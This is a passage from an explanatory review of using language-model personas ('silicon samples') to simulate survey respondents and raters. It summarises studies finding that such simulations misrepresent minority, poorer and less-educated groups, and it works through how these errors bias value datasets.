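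Silicon samples are attractive for value data because a developer with too few raters who left school early could simulate hundreds more in minutes. Unlike PLURAL, which starts from real people's survey answers, a silicon sample usually starts from only a description of each person, and the model supplies the opinions.

### Less accurate than the survey average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) tested this use of personas on the groups that value data tends to miss. Ratto asked three leading models to answer survey questions as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income or employment, and compared the results with those groups' real answers in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values.

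The personas were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That baseline is hard to beat when groups differ only a little. Suppose 55% of people without degrees and 45% of graduates agree with a statement. The average, 50%, is off by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 70% and 30% correctly identifies which group agrees more, but it is off by 15 points for each. Even a model that gets the overall average right beats the baseline only if it also gets the direction of the gap right and predicts a gap less than twice the actual size.

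The models were less accurate for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, so no single correction would fix both. Their answers also rarely showed which groups differed most. On some questions about everyday experience, such as access to services, the differences between groups disappeared from the models' answers. A simulated poor person could therefore have opinions that are too extreme but report no more trouble seeing a doctor than anyone else. Switching models might not help, because different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

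One comment from the data that Occhipinti and colleagues used illustrates the exaggeration. It says, with some swearing, that old men should stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was from 1 to 5, and both groups averaged 2.5. Llama 70B averaged 2.45 when told to answer as a man and 1.2 when told to answer as a woman. Eight raters are too few to show what men and women in general think of the comment.

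Pew compared its human polls with synthetic surveys of "digital twins", which are simulated respondents modelled on the profiles of individual people (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as text-davinci-003 did in 2023. These results fit Ratto's, although Pew is not a neutral party, since polling is its work and its policy is that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

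The polling company Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an even clearer interest in the outcome. Its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger simulated sample, like 100,000 raters recruited from a biased source, reduces random error but not bias.

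Human polls have errors too. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with polling averages in 14 Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. Simulation was less accurate but not useless, though pollsters and journalists had covered these races for months.

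### When a persona helps

Personas do better when the groups are far apart. If 80% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's agree with a policy, the average of 50% is wrong by 30 points for both. A model that exaggerates the shares to 95% and 5% is wrong by only 15. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, scored by distance from the answers of each party's supporters, so lower is better. Personas with demographic details scored 0.098 with one model and 0.257 with another, while drawing everyone's answers from the overall results scored 0.347. Most differences by income are probably much smaller than those between parties, which may be why Ratto's result was so different.

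Nationality can help for the same reason. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. For Chile, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) found that simulated answers to questions about trust were more than 90% accurate, but results on other questions varied a lot. The match was best for people aged 45 to 59.

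The form of the prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues, tested five open models on 15 demographic groups. Prompts that used an interview style or implied a background through a name produced fewer stereotypes and smaller disparities between groups than other prompts. Larger models did not do better, and the model with the best results had only 7 billion parameters.

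A prompt that predicts individuals better can describe the group worse. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes predicts 60% of the people correctly but makes the group look unanimous. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split but predicts only 52% of the people correctly (0.6² + 0.4²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found a conflict of this kind in real data, although it used only two questions and 340 respondents. For value data, matching the group's split usually matters more, because a minority disappears if every simulated member gives the majority's answer.

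Predictions improve most reliably when the model knows more about each person. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes a study in which a model predicted how 1,052 American adults answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model was right 60.4% of the time when given only demographic details, and 72.8% of the time when given an interview and the person's other survey answers. People who took the survey twice matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so there was little room left for improvement.

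That impressive result could let a developer ask more questions of people who have already taken part. It can't replace people who haven't, because someone must interview them first. The review also warns that an interview may already contain the answer to a test question, so the model may look up the answer rather than predict it.

### Simulating the people who are missing

Developers most want to simulate the people who are missing from the data, but a model's training text probably contains little that these people wrote and more that others wrote about them. If a prompt describes a woman who left school at 14, the model's answer may draw more on the writing of novelists, reporters and social scientists than on anything such women wrote. The rice farmer example in PLURAL suggests that this can happen even when the model has real survey answers to work from.

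The earlier example of answers A and B shows how this could affect a dataset. The developer had 100 raters without degrees, of whom 70 preferred A, and 900 graduates, of whom 270 did. To balance the groups, the developer now adds 800 simulated non-graduates. If the model makes them resemble graduates, so that only 40% prefer A, the total is 70 + 320 + 270, or 660 out of 1,800. That gives an estimate of about 37%, only slightly closer to the true figure of 50% than the original 34%. If the model instead exaggerates the difference between the groups, so that 95% prefer A, the estimate is 61%. Weighting the 100 real people would have given the correct 50% in this case.

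The simulated version also looks more trustworthy than it is. A sample of 1,800 people suggests a margin of error of about 2 points, and nothing in the data would reveal an error of 11 or 13 points. The developer could detect that error only by surveying more people without degrees, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

Scarce training text may explain why models are worse at simulating poorer people. Ratto's results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic prompts moved models towards the judgements of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, but only in versions trained to follow instructions. The base versions had learned from the same web text, so the later training must contribute. Less-educated people are often scarce among the raters at that stage as well.

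Simulated answers could also make the shortage worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that if researchers publish simulated answers as equivalent to human data, developers may collect them from the web and train the next models on them. Those models would learn the distortions as though they were human opinions. Researchers might then be unable to detect the distortions, because the survey data they used for comparison would also contain answers from models.
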